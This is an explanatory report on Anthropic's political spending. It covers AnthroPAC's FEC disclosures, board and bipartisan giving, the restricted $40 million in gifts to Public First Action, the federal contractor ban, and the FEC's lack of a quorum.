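Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) group that campaigns for AI safety rules and has ties to a network of super PACs. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, launched the effort in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future.

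Critics had seen a possible loophole before Anthropic gave anything. A contractor could give to the nonprofit, which could pass the money to a super PAC, and the super PAC's reports would name only the nonprofit. Craig Holman of Public Citizen, a group that favors tighter campaign finance rules, told the Washington Examiner that a gift earmarked for the super PAC would still be illegal. But he said the FEC tends to "look the other way" when contractors give indirectly. When the Examiner asked, neither Carson nor a spokesperson would promise to refuse money from Anthropic. Carson said the group had talked to donors inside and outside the industry and attracted a "diverse coalition".

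When Anthropic announced its first $20 million in February, many outlets assumed the money was for elections. Bloomberg Government wrote that it would strengthen the fight against Leading the Future.

In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that this was wrong. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had barred Public First Action from using the gift to influence federal elections and had given it only to educate the public and promote responsible AI. Transformer had made the same mistake in its earlier coverage. It wrote that Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the contractor ban.

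By then the misunderstanding had lasted two months, and it probably helped Public First Action. Politicians and other donors could believe that a fast-growing AI company was paying for the group's election work and might soon pay for more. Transformer suggested that without that money the group might be a "paper tiger". Carson had always admitted the group had much less money than Leading the Future, but argued it needed less because the public was on its side. In February he said the group had raised nearly $50 million. When Transformer asked how much of its money Public First Action could use for elections, a spokesperson did not say.

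Anthropic was more open about the second $20 million. In its July announcement, it said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for "federal, state, or local office". That restriction is broader than the one it described in April, when it mentioned only federal elections, and broader than the contractor ban requires.

Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reported the restriction but also described Public First Action as supporting two committees that "give money to candidates". The committees are super PACs, which can't give money to candidates.

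### Does the restriction make a difference?

Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic among the AI donors giving money "in an open effort to elect candidates" who share their policy views. That description fits the donors to Leading the Future well, but it fits Anthropic's gifts poorly if Public First Action is keeping to the restriction.

A better argument for treating the gifts as election money is that money is interchangeable. If Anthropic pays for Public First Action's educational work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Anthropic's first gift, for example, may have made it easier for the group to afford the nearly $10 million it sent to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

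Tax law strengthens this argument. A 501(c)(4) group may not make election work its primary activity, which people usually take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on elections. Suppose a group has $30 million in unrestricted donations. It could spend just under $15 million on elections. If a company then gives it $40 million for education only, its budget rises to $70 million, and it can spend all $30 million of the unrestricted money on elections while staying below half. The company's gift doubles what the group can spend on elections, even though none of that gift goes to them.

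A restricted gift, however, frees up money only if the group would otherwise have spent its own on the same work. If Public First Action used Anthropic's $40 million for educational campaigns that it could not otherwise have afforded, the gift left it no more money for super PACs than it had before. The group has taken on large projects, including a $15 million effort, announced in July, to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

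The law also allows much the same thing in a connected PAC, where the company pays the overhead, which leaves more of the employees' money for candidates.

It can also be hard to tell education from campaigning. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call him in support of AI safeguards. Transformer noted that the advertisement would not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules, because it did not tell anyone how to vote. But it praised a politician by name in an election year, and many viewers would have taken it for a campaign advertisement. Whether the group could use Anthropic's money for a similar advertisement depends on how their agreement defines influencing an election.

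The restriction very likely keeps the gifts legal. The contractor ban depends on a gift's purpose, and a written condition against election use would be good evidence of another purpose. But the gifts may still have helped Public First Action's super PACs indirectly. The public also has to rely mostly on Anthropic's word about the restriction, since nonprofits generally don't have to name their donors or publish the terms of a gift.

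### What the ban explains about AnthroPAC

The contractor ban is a good explanation for why Anthropic did not give its own money to a super PAC. It may also explain why OpenAI's money reached Leading the Future only through Greg Brockman's personal gifts, since OpenAI also has an agreement with the Pentagon.

The ban also makes a connected PAC more useful to a contractor than to other companies. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* (2026), by the lawyer Llewelyn Engel, describes a connected PAC as the "lawful path" for contractors that want to take part in federal elections. A company without federal contracts can run a connected PAC, give to super PACs or buy its own advertising, but in April 2026 the connected PAC was the only one of these options that was clearly legal for Anthropic.

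Anthropic may have chosen this form because of the contractor ban, but that is only an inference. Neither its April statement about the first gift nor its July announcement mentions the ban. The April disclosure came right after a question about the ban, which suggests that the company had the rule in mind when it restricted the gift, but this is little evidence of why it set up AnthroPAC.

Like other large technology companies, Anthropic also had reason to want a connected PAC because such a PAC can give money directly to members of Congress while the company pays its overhead. Even if Anthropic had never sold anything to the government, it would have needed AnthroPAC or a similar PAC to send $3,500 to a senator's campaign.

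## What AnthroPAC must disclose

Like all federal PACs, AnthroPAC must tell the FEC where its money came from and where it went, and the FEC publishes these reports online. The public can therefore check AnthroPAC's finances, unlike the terms of Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action.

### The reports and their due dates

AnthroPAC's first filing was its registration on April 3, 2026. Since then it has had to file regular reports with the FEC on Form 3X, which PACs and party committees use to list their receipts and spending. According to the FEC, a new committee's first report must also cover anything it did before registering, including any donations it received.

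In an election year, a PAC may file monthly or quarterly. Quarterly filers must also file a report before a primary if they have made contributions for it that they haven't yet reported, and states hold primaries on different dates. In *Compliance Reminder*, a note from the law firm Akin Gump, Weiman encourages active PACs to file monthly so that they don't have to track all the primary dates.

AnthroPAC probably files monthly. The employees who seem to give through payroll have one entry per month, and a PAC may combine a donor's payroll deductions into one entry per report. The schedule below assumes monthly filing, and its last three rows come from the FEC's *General election report notice for monthly filing PACs and parties (2026)*.

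| Report | Period covered | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Six monthly reports | The previous month | The 20th of each month, May to October |
| Pre-general | October 1–14 | October 22 |
| Post-general | October 15–November 23 | December 3 |
| Year-end | November 24–December 31 | January 31, 2027 |

The pre-general and post-general reports replace the monthly reports due in November and December. A quarterly filer would have reported on July 15 and October 15 instead of monthly, but its election and year-end deadlines would have been the same. Transformer's totals for AnthroPAC run to October 14, the last day of the pre-general period, so AnthroPAC evidently filed its pre-general report.

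### What Form 3X shows

The summary page gives the committee's cash at the start and end of the period, its total receipts and spending, and its debts. The pages after it break the totals down. These lines matter most for AnthroPAC:

| Line | What it shows |
|---|---|
| 11(a)(i) | Gifts from people who have given more than $200 that year, with each gift listed on Schedule A |
| 11(a)(ii) | The total from smaller donors, without names |
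| 21(b) | Running costs that the PAC pays itself |
| 23 | Gifts to candidates, parties and other PACs, with each gift listed on Schedule B |
| 24 | Independent expenditures, listed on Schedule E |
| 28(a) | Refunds to individual donors |

The $200 threshold applies to a donor's total for the calendar year. An employee who gives $15 a month never appears by name, while one who gives $50 a month appears from the fifth payment.

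Each Schedule A entry gives the donor's name, mailing address, employer and occupation, the date and amount of the gift, and the donor's total for the year. Transformer warns that filers occasionally list the wrong employer. The form bars anyone from using the donors' details to ask for contributions or for commercial purposes.

AnthroPAC must list every contribution it makes to a candidate, however small. Schedule B has boxes for the office the candidate is seeking and the election the money is for, so it is the place to look for an explanation of the $7,500 for Senator Risch.

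### Following $5,000

Suppose an Anthropic engineer gives AnthroPAC $5,000 on October 6, and on October 9 AnthroPAC gives a House candidate $5,000 for the general election. The public could see both payments 12 days before the election.

| Step | Where it appears | Public by |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer pays AnthroPAC | AnthroPAC's pre-general report, Schedule A | October 22 |
| AnthroPAC pays the campaign | AnthroPAC's pre-general report, Schedule B | October 22 |
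| The campaign receives the money | The campaign's own pre-general report | October 22 |

If the engineer instead gave two weeks later, on October 20, AnthroPAC would not have to name the engineer until December 3, a month after the election. It also would not have to report its own late contributions to candidates any sooner. PACs may have to report independent expenditures within 24 or 48 hours, but the FEC does not require this for contributions to candidates.

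The candidate's campaign, however, must report any contribution of $1,000 or more within 48 hours if it arrives between 20 days and two days before the election. Voters could therefore learn in October that AnthroPAC had given the candidate $5,000, but not which employees had recently given to the PAC.

AnthroPAC pools its contributions, so no report would link an individual employee to a candidate. Anyone can see that 51 employees gave the maximum and that Chuck Schumer's campaign received $3,500, but not which employees' money went to the campaign.

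Some groups plan around the disclosure deadlines. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes Lead Left, a new super PAC that spent more than $2.4 million on advertisements in Democratic primaries and legally timed its activity to avoid having to name its donors until after the primaries.

### What AnthroPAC can keep private

AnthroPAC does not have to publish:

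- what Anthropic spends on its staff, lawyers and fundraising
- the minutes of its board meetings
- its reasons for supporting a candidate
- the names of people who give $200 or less in a year

The small donors matter least, since they supplied at most about 11 percent of what AnthroPAC had raised by mid-October.

More importantly, the reports don't have to explain why AnthroPAC gave to a candidate. Schedule B has a space for the purpose of each payment, but a PAC can write only "contribution". The reports show that AnthroPAC gave Representative Jay Obernolte $3,500, but not whether it liked his record on AI, wanted a meeting or had some other reason.

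### Super PACs name their donors too

Connected PACs and super PACs both disclose their donors on Form 3X, with the same $200 threshold.

Adam Jermyn, a research scientist at Anthropic, gave $5,000 to AnthroPAC and $5,000 to the super PAC Public First in 2026. Both gifts are on the public record, as is Dario Amodei's $1 million gift to Public First, which the Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*.

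Amodei made his gift on May 4, but Public First files quarterly and did not report it until 72 days later, at 11:10 p.m. on the day the report was due. A monthly filer would have had to report it by June 20.

Super PACs generally disclose more about their running costs than connected PACs, whose sponsors can pay those costs without disclosing them. Public First's report even lists a $2.30 fee to a payment processor.

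The sharper contrast is with 501(c)(4) groups, which generally don't have to name their donors at all.

| | AnthroPAC | A super PAC | A 501(c)(4) group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports to the FEC | Yes | Yes | No, but it must report independent expenditures |
| Names of donors above $200 | Public | Public | Generally private |
| Running costs | Private if Anthropic pays them | Public | Public only as totals on a yearly tax return |

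A super PAC can also take money from a 501(c)(4) group, and its report then names the group but not the group's donors. For example, Citation Needed lists a $1 million payment from Public First Action to its super PAC network on February 24, 2026. Readers know that Anthropic funds Public First Action only because Anthropic announced its gifts. The group's other donors are not public.

In November, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) complained to the FEC about a more extreme case. CREW's *FEC should investigate Alaska nonprofit and super PAC’s apparent straw donor scheme* (2026) alleges that an obscure nonprofit, Alaska Headwaters, was a straw donor for millions of dollars given to a super PAC in Alaska's Senate race. A straw donor illegally gives another person's money under their own name.

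AnthroPAC's donors can't do much to hide their identities in this way, because it may not take money from companies, including nonprofit corporations. Nearly every name on its donor list should be a person's.

### Who gets a super PAC's money?

A PAC must also name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year and give the date, amount and purpose of each payment. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), filed with the FEC on May 5, accuses two super PACs in the Leading the Future network of evading this rule.

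One of the super PACs, Think Big, reported paying about $6.5 million, or 96.8 percent of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants. The other, American Mission, reported paying more than $4.1 million, or 94.4 percent, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and used mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website or any apparent clients outside the network. Yet the super PACs reported paying them for a wide range of services, including television advertising, text messages and consulting.

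Campaign Legal Center argues that the two companies were passing the money to other firms that did the work. If so, the public can see that the super PACs spent more than $10 million but not who ultimately received it. Campaign Legal Center suggests that some firms may have wanted to avoid being seen working for opponents of AI regulation.

Using subcontractors is legal in itself. In a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC said a committee need not list the firms its media company pays. It relied on the facts that the company was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length, and expected to have other clients.

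The FEC has punished campaigns for using a vendor to hide a payment. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, paid for phone calls through his media firm because he didn't want his reports to name the company that made the calls, which had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. The media firm had nothing to do with the calls.

The evidence against the two super PACs is strong but circumstantial. Two unrelated companies would be unlikely to start on the same day, with the same kind of address and no visible customers outside one political network. But the complaint does not identify who runs the companies or name any firm they paid.

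The law is also less settled than the complaint suggests. Three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar case against a group called MAGA PAC. They explained in 2022 that a committee must report whom its vendor paid only if the vendor is "merely a conduit" for someone else's money. Campaign Legal Center thinks they were wrong and has challenged the dismissal in court.

This problem has barely affected AnthroPAC so far, because nearly all its spending has been contributions to candidates, parties and other PACs, which file their own reports. It could matter if AnthroPAC started buying advertising.

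### A regulator without a quorum

The FEC has not been able to rule on any of these complaints. It has six seats and needs a quorum of four commissioners to make major decisions. It lost its quorum in the spring of 2025, after President Trump fired one Democratic commissioner and two Republicans resigned. Another Republican left later that year, leaving only two commissioners, both Democrats.

NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) reports that the FEC could not investigate suspected violations, issue fines, complete audits, write rules or give formal legal advice. In April 2026, the FEC told a court that it could not authorize its own defense in a lawsuit (FEC, 2026).

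After a year without a quorum, the commission's chair, Shana Broussard, asked the White House and the Senate to act. "Optimally, the Commission should have six commissioners, but we'll take four," she wrote in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026).

Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the FEC in February. A Senate committee approved them in a party-line vote on December 1, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). The full Senate was expected to confirm them on the evening of December 7.

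New FEC commissioners would inherit more than 300 unresolved cases. About a third are close to the five-year deadline for seeking fines, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). The agency is also losing experienced staff.

Restoring the quorum would not guarantee enforcement. Perkins Coie notes that the FEC's main decisions generally need four votes. With only four commissioners in office, both Democrats and both Republicans would have to agree to investigate Think Big and American Mission.

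### What an unenforced duty is worth

AnthroPAC's duty to report did not lapse while the FEC lacked a quorum. The Congressional Research Service explains that campaign finance law stays in force during such periods and that the FEC can enforce it later. The Justice Department can prosecute crimes in the meantime. Because the FEC has five years to seek a fine, AnthroPAC could face one in 2031 for a mistake in a 2026 report.

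FEC staff have also kept publishing reports and flagging problems such as missing data and excessive contributions. They could ask AnthroPAC about the $7,500 for Risch or the two payments to Fongress PAC, even though the commission could not impose a fine without a quorum.

But a fine several years later does little to deter a group that wants to hide something until after an election. By then the group may have shut down, and it is too late for voters to use the information.

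Without an active regulator, disclosure rules work best when two committees have to report the same payment. AnthroPAC reports its check to a senator's campaign, and the campaign reports receiving it. If either leaves it out, a journalist can find the gap by comparing the two filings. A payment from Lantern to a subcontractor has no second report to compare, so uncovering it would probably take an investigation.

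## The bipartisan board and whose views the money carries

According to The Hill, a bipartisan board of directors oversees AnthroPAC. The committee's reports to the FEC name the politicians it supports, but not the people who chose them. Anthropic does not appear to have published the names of the board's members, how it appoints them or how they vote.

Federal law requires a PAC to have a treasurer, and a PAC may not accept or spend money while that post is vacant. The law doesn't require a PAC to have a board or to support both parties. A company could set up a connected PAC that gave only to Democrats and let one executive make every decision. The bipartisan board is therefore company policy, and Anthropic could drop it without anyone's permission.

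### Who makes the decisions

The best evidence of how AnthroPAC chooses candidates is a job notice for someone to run it, posted on the website of the Public Affairs Council, an association for people who work in corporate lobbying and PACs. The notice mentions regular reports to a "bipartisan Steering Committee and Advisory Board", which suggests two bodies rather than the single board described in news reports.

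The person hired would plan AnthroPAC's donations with the company's "government relations leadership", the executives in charge of lobbying, and would look for candidates in both parties who are "aligned with Anthropic's policy objectives" and recommend whom to support. The Washington Examiner similarly reported in April that AnthroPAC would back candidates who fit Anthropic's interests in shaping federal AI policy.

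The company's lobbyists therefore help draw up the list of candidates, and the company's goals are the test for getting onto it. The notice gives donors no part in the choice. The board may have the power to reject a recommendation, but the notice mentions only reporting to the board.

"Bipartisan" also doesn't specify the balance between the parties. The board could have three Democrats and three Republicans, or five Democrats and one Republican. Anthropic should be able to find members from both parties, since Amodei has written that the company has "hired Republicans and Democrats alike".

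### How evenly AnthroPAC split its money

The board's rules are unpublished, so the best test of the policy is where the money went. Transformer's list of December 1, 2026, shows $104,000 going to 43 Republican candidates and $94,250 to 38 Democrats. Republicans got about 52 percent of the total, but the average Democrat got slightly more than the average Republican.

The list doesn't give a party for the other PACs that AnthroPAC supported, but some of their names make it clear. Five belong to groups of Democrats: the New Democrat Coalition, the Congressional Black Caucus, the Hispanic and Asian American members' PACs (CHC BOLD and Aspire), and Elect Democratic Women. The House Conservatives Fund is Republican, as are the Laurel Lee Victory Fund and Fongress PAC, which appears to belong to Representative Vince Fong.

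| Recipients | Republican | Democratic |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | $104,000 | $94,250 |
| Party committees | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| PACs of groups of politicians | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| PACs named after one politician | $10,500 | $0 |
| Total | $149,500 | $149,250 |

The two totals are only $250 apart, partly by luck, because the table leaves out $23,000 that went to eight PACs with less obvious names, such as Spike PAC and In the Arena PAC. But even if all of that money went to one party's PACs, that party's share would still be below 54 percent.

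The dates also suggest that someone was tracking the balance between the parties. AnthroPAC gave to the Senate Democrats' and Senate Republicans' campaign committees on the same day, August 6. But it gave to the House Republicans' committee almost three months before the House Democrats'.

AnthroPAC often supported both the Republican who chaired a committee and the leading Democrat on it.

| Committee | Republican chair | Leading Democrat |
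|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | Brett Guthrie, $3,500 | Frank Pallone, $2,500 |
| House Foreign Affairs | Brian Mast, $2,500 | Gregory Meeks, $2,500 |
| House Intelligence | Rick Crawford, $1,000 | Jim Himes, $2,000 |
| Senate Intelligence | Tom Cotton, $2,500 | Mark Warner, $2,500 |

A company's PAC would give to members of both parties on the same committee if the company wanted a hearing whichever party ran the committee, but not if the company wanted one party to win.

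AnthroPAC evidently did not strictly require agreement with Anthropic on AI policy. In May 2025 almost every House Republican, including those on AnthroPAC's list, voted for a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats before firm’s federal AI vendor list* recounts that Dario Amodei argued against that provision in the New York Times that June. The Senate later removed it. A vote on a huge budget bill is weak evidence of anyone's views on AI, but it's still hard to describe all these members as Anthropic's allies.

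Anthropic similarly hires lobbying firms close to each party, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. One firm, Avenue Solutions, advertises its relationships with Democratic members of Congress and their staff.

### The doubts in April

When Anthropic registered AnthroPAC, several allies of President Trump doubted that it would give to both parties. They included David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised Trump on AI, and Katie Miller, a podcaster and former Trump aide. The Hill reported that they cited the company's bad relationship with the administration and past donations to Democrats.

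They had some reason for doubt. Anthropic was suing the government at the time, and its employees' best-known political gifts had gone to Democrats. AnthroPAC also had no record of supporting candidates. In May, Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reported that the PAC had raised $119,019 but had not yet chosen any candidates.

The skeptics' prediction was wrong. Republicans got about half the money, including gifts to Tom Emmer, the third-ranking Republican in the House, and to close Trump allies such as Senators Jim Banks and Bernie Moreno. The criticism may have contributed to this balance, because a lopsided list would have embarrassed Anthropic while it was trying to repair its relationship with the White House.

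One election is a short record, though. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress in 2026, so a company seeking influence had good reason to support them whatever its leaders' politics. If AnthroPAC later shifts its giving toward whichever party gains power, that would suggest its bipartisan giving reflects the company's need for access more than a commitment to both parties.

### The $200 million "from Anthropic"

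Critics have also claimed that 99 percent of $200 million in donations "from Anthropic" went to Democrats, but Anthropic did not give $200 million. Its known political gifts are the $40 million to Public First Action, money the company says cannot be used for elections.

The Washington Examiner published an earlier version of the claim in 2025. It put the total at more than $174 million over several election cycles and attributed the money to Anthropic's "CEO, board members, and investors". The largest gifts it described came from people who did not work at the company.

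| Donor | Connection to Anthropic | Gifts to Democratic causes |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Early investor | $38 million to a super PAC backing Kamala Harris |
| Reed Hastings | Board member since May 2025 | More than $20 million |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Investor in 2021 | $5.6 million in support of Joe Biden in 2020 |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | More than $214,000 |

These gifts add up to about $64 million, and the article doesn't itemize the other $110 million. Amodei's share is about an eighth of 1 percent of the $174 million.

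Some of the gifts also came before the donor had any connection to Anthropic. Hastings made the donations before joining the board. Bankman-Fried supported Biden in 2020, before Anthropic was founded in January 2021. Nearly all of Bankman-Fried's $5.6 million must have gone to outside groups rather than to Biden's campaign, as the Examiner says, because the law then capped one person's gifts to a presidential campaign at $5,600 for the primary and general elections together.

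The total keeps changing because the claim has no fixed definition of who counts as "Anthropic". *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, puts it at $611 million, with 99.8 percent going to Democrats. The report also counts large donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has long worried about AI. It attributes $135 million to Moskovitz alone, which would be two-thirds of the $200 million in the better-known version.

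Employees gave far less, $998,000 according to press reports, with 82 percent going to Democrats. Transformer counted a similar amount, more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026. Even if employees had given all $998,000 to Republicans, it would have been only half a percent of $200 million. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about the people who fund AnthroPAC from the 99 percent figure.

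Many of Anthropic's wealthy backers are Democrats, as critics say, and a director such as Hastings has power over the company. But the $5,000 cap applies to them too. Even if Moskovitz gave AnthroPAC the maximum, his $5,000 would be about 1 percent of what the PAC raised by mid-October.

### What employees do with their own money

The 82 percent figure for employees is still far from AnthroPAC's even split. If AnthroPAC had divided its gifts to candidates the way employees reportedly divided theirs, Democrats would have received about $163,000 instead of $94,250.

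Transformer lists $780,162 in direct gifts from employees to seven candidates, all Democrats: Alex Bores, Scott Wiener, Manny Rutinel, Mallory McMorrow, Abdul El-Sayed, Valerie Foushee and Colin Allred. AnthroPAC gave nothing to any of them.

Of the 51 employees who gave AnthroPAC the $5,000 maximum, at least 24 also gave to one or more of these seven Democrats. Jan Leike gave $7,000 each to five of the Democrats, or $35,000 in total. Leike also gave AnthroPAC $5,000, roughly half of which in effect went to Republicans.

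Transformer tracks only political spending connected to AI, so its list is not a fair sample of employees' politics. For example, it leaves out the Republican donations of Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, found that Brown's few earlier federal donations all went to Democrats or Bernie Sanders, beginning with $35 to Sanders in 2016. Brown's wife, Michelle Valentine, began giving to Republicans in April 2026, during the company's dispute with the administration.

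Brown then gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee, according to Shultz (2026) in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*. The super PAC gift was larger than AnthroPAC's combined gifts to its 81 candidates. Shultz thinks the change was a convenient rebranding for a company that needed allies in the White House. That may be unfair to Brown, since people do change their politics, but the timing supports the suspicion.

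Employees' personal gifts can also serve their company's interests. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) reported that the donations came as state lawmakers were considering AI safety rules. An Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that employees give "as private citizens", and nothing in the filings contradicts this. But an engineer who thinks AI needs regulation may want the same law as the company's lobbyists.

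Transformer found that employees who had donated by the end of March had given more than $12,500 on average, which implies only about 70 donors. These donors may care much more about politics than their colleagues, so their gifts are a poor guide to what Anthropic's staff as a whole believe.

### Why would a Democrat give to AnthroPAC?

An employee who supports Democrats might still have good reasons to give to AnthroPAC. Republicans controlled Congress, so a safety law needed Republican votes. Someone who cares more about AI than party politics could reasonably pay to be heard by both parties. Leike's other gifts fit this explanation. They include $100,000 to each of two super PACs in the Public First network, one supporting Democrats and the other Republicans.

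Other employees may see donating to AnthroPAC as part of their job. At least 12 of its donors have "Public Policy" in their job titles, and together they gave $27,160. They include seven of the 24 people who each gave $2,080 in five payments. Policy staff have a professional interest in good relationships with Congress, and they may also feel the most pressure to donate.

The early donors gave before AnthroPAC had chosen any candidates, so they had to trust the company's judgment. Donors in 2027 will be able to see which candidates it chose, and anyone who objects can stop giving.

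In *How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities* (2018), Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, studied donors to PACs that give to both parties to gain access to lawmakers. Li found that donors held back money after their PAC supported politicians from the party they opposed. A survey of corporate PAC donors showed that they knew how their PACs divided money between the parties, and an experiment within the survey produced the same reaction.

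This gives donors some power over a PAC even if they have no vote. AnthroPAC's even split could therefore cost it money, since so many of its donors support Democrats. The 2026 record is too short to show whether this is happening. The payroll donors seem to have kept giving through September, but AnthroPAC's first dated gifts were from late June, and the public could not see them until July.

Companies accept this cost because they want access to the lawmakers who matter to them. *Money in Exile* (Powell and Grimmer 2016) studied members of Congress who lost committee seats after their party did badly in an election. Their views had not changed, but they had less power over the industries their old committees oversaw, and companies in those industries then gave them less. This is strong evidence that corporate PACs follow the company's interests, because an employee who liked a politician's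 values would have little reason to stop giving when the politician lost a committee seat.

### Does the boss influence employees' gifts?

A company's leaders may also affect where employees send their personal donations. In *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?* (2020), Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang compared the donations of chief executives and their employees at large American companies. Employees gave about three times as much to candidates their chief executive supported as to other candidates.

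Some of this is surely selection, because people often choose to work with others who share their views. But the pattern also held around changes of chief executive, when most of the workforce stayed the same, which suggests that the chief executive has some influence. That influence need not involve a threat, since an employee may trust a boss's judgment or hope to impress them.

Mission Local found that Amodei and some Anthropic staff gave to the same super PAC, Public First. Donations from people at OpenAI were more divided. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave a combined $50 million to super PAC networks, including Leading the Future, whose affiliate Think Big spent $6 million against Bores, while 16 OpenAI employees gave Bores a total of $86,000.

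Li told Mission Local that OpenAI's employees "are not blindly following" their employer, and said that skilled AI workers are hard to replace. Anthropic's workers are also hard to replace, so crude pressure is less likely there than at a company whose workers fear for their jobs. But donation records can't show whether Anthropic's employees agree with Amodei because of his influence or joined the company because they already agreed with him. The company's founders left OpenAI over concerns about safety, so the second explanation probably accounts for more of the agreement.

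### What does a gift buy?

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman tested whether donations help people get meetings with lawmakers. A political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. It told a randomly chosen group of offices that the attendees were donors and did not mention donations to the rest.

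Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. The offices that heard about the donations were chosen at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from the offices' politics or the visitors' backgrounds. This is much better evidence than the usual comparison between lawmakers who received money and those who did not.

The experiment doesn't show how much AnthroPAC's checks are worth to Anthropic. The visitors were ordinary people who would otherwise have struggled to get a senior official's attention. Anthropic is a leading AI company, and most members of Congress would probably meet its executives without a $2,500 check. The checks might matter more for smaller things, such as how quickly an aide answers an email about a draft bill.

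Even if a donation helps a donor get a meeting, it may not change how the lawmaker votes. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of PAC gifts and votes in Congress. In about three out of four cases, the gifts had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite effect from what the donor would have wanted.

Newer work on whether companies profit from their contributions reaches a similar conclusion. *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), by Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, compared companies that had supported the narrow winner of an election with companies that had supported the narrow loser. It found no evidence that the winners' supporters saw their stock do better, as it should have if contributions bought valuable favors.

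These studies could miss small favors, such as a changed definition in a long bill, which might matter a great deal to one company without showing up in votes or stock prices. A PAC gift probably makes a meeting more likely but rarely changes a vote by itself.

### The case for AnthroPAC, and the case against

AnthroPAC's defenders can point out that donations are voluntary, each donor's share is small, and the recipients are public. Giving to both parties also moves some money away from bitter partisan contests. Closing AnthroPAC would probably not make politics any cleaner, because Anthropic would still employ lobbyists and its richest employees could still write large checks to super PACs.

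Critics can answer that employees' consent doesn't make the money any less useful to the company. Bloomberg Government described AnthroPAC in April as a way for Anthropic to make campaign contributions, and a senator's staff will probably see it the same way. The company's name is on the check, its lobbyists help choose who gets one, and they are likely to attend the meeting that follows. People who want Congress to do something different and have no PAC may wait longer for a meeting.

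The critics have the better argument about whose views the money carries. AnthroPAC's gifts mainly reflect Anthropic's interests, even though employees fund them voluntarily. Many donors share some of those interests, especially on AI safety, but few would have chosen these 81 candidates themselves.

This makes the secrecy about the board harder to justify, though it doesn't make AnthroPAC corrupt, or even unusual for a corporate PAC. Anthropic could easily publish the members' names and the rules they use to pick candidates, which would let employees see who is spending their money. It could also let each donor choose which party their gift supports, but if most chose Democrats, AnthroPAC would have to give up its even split.
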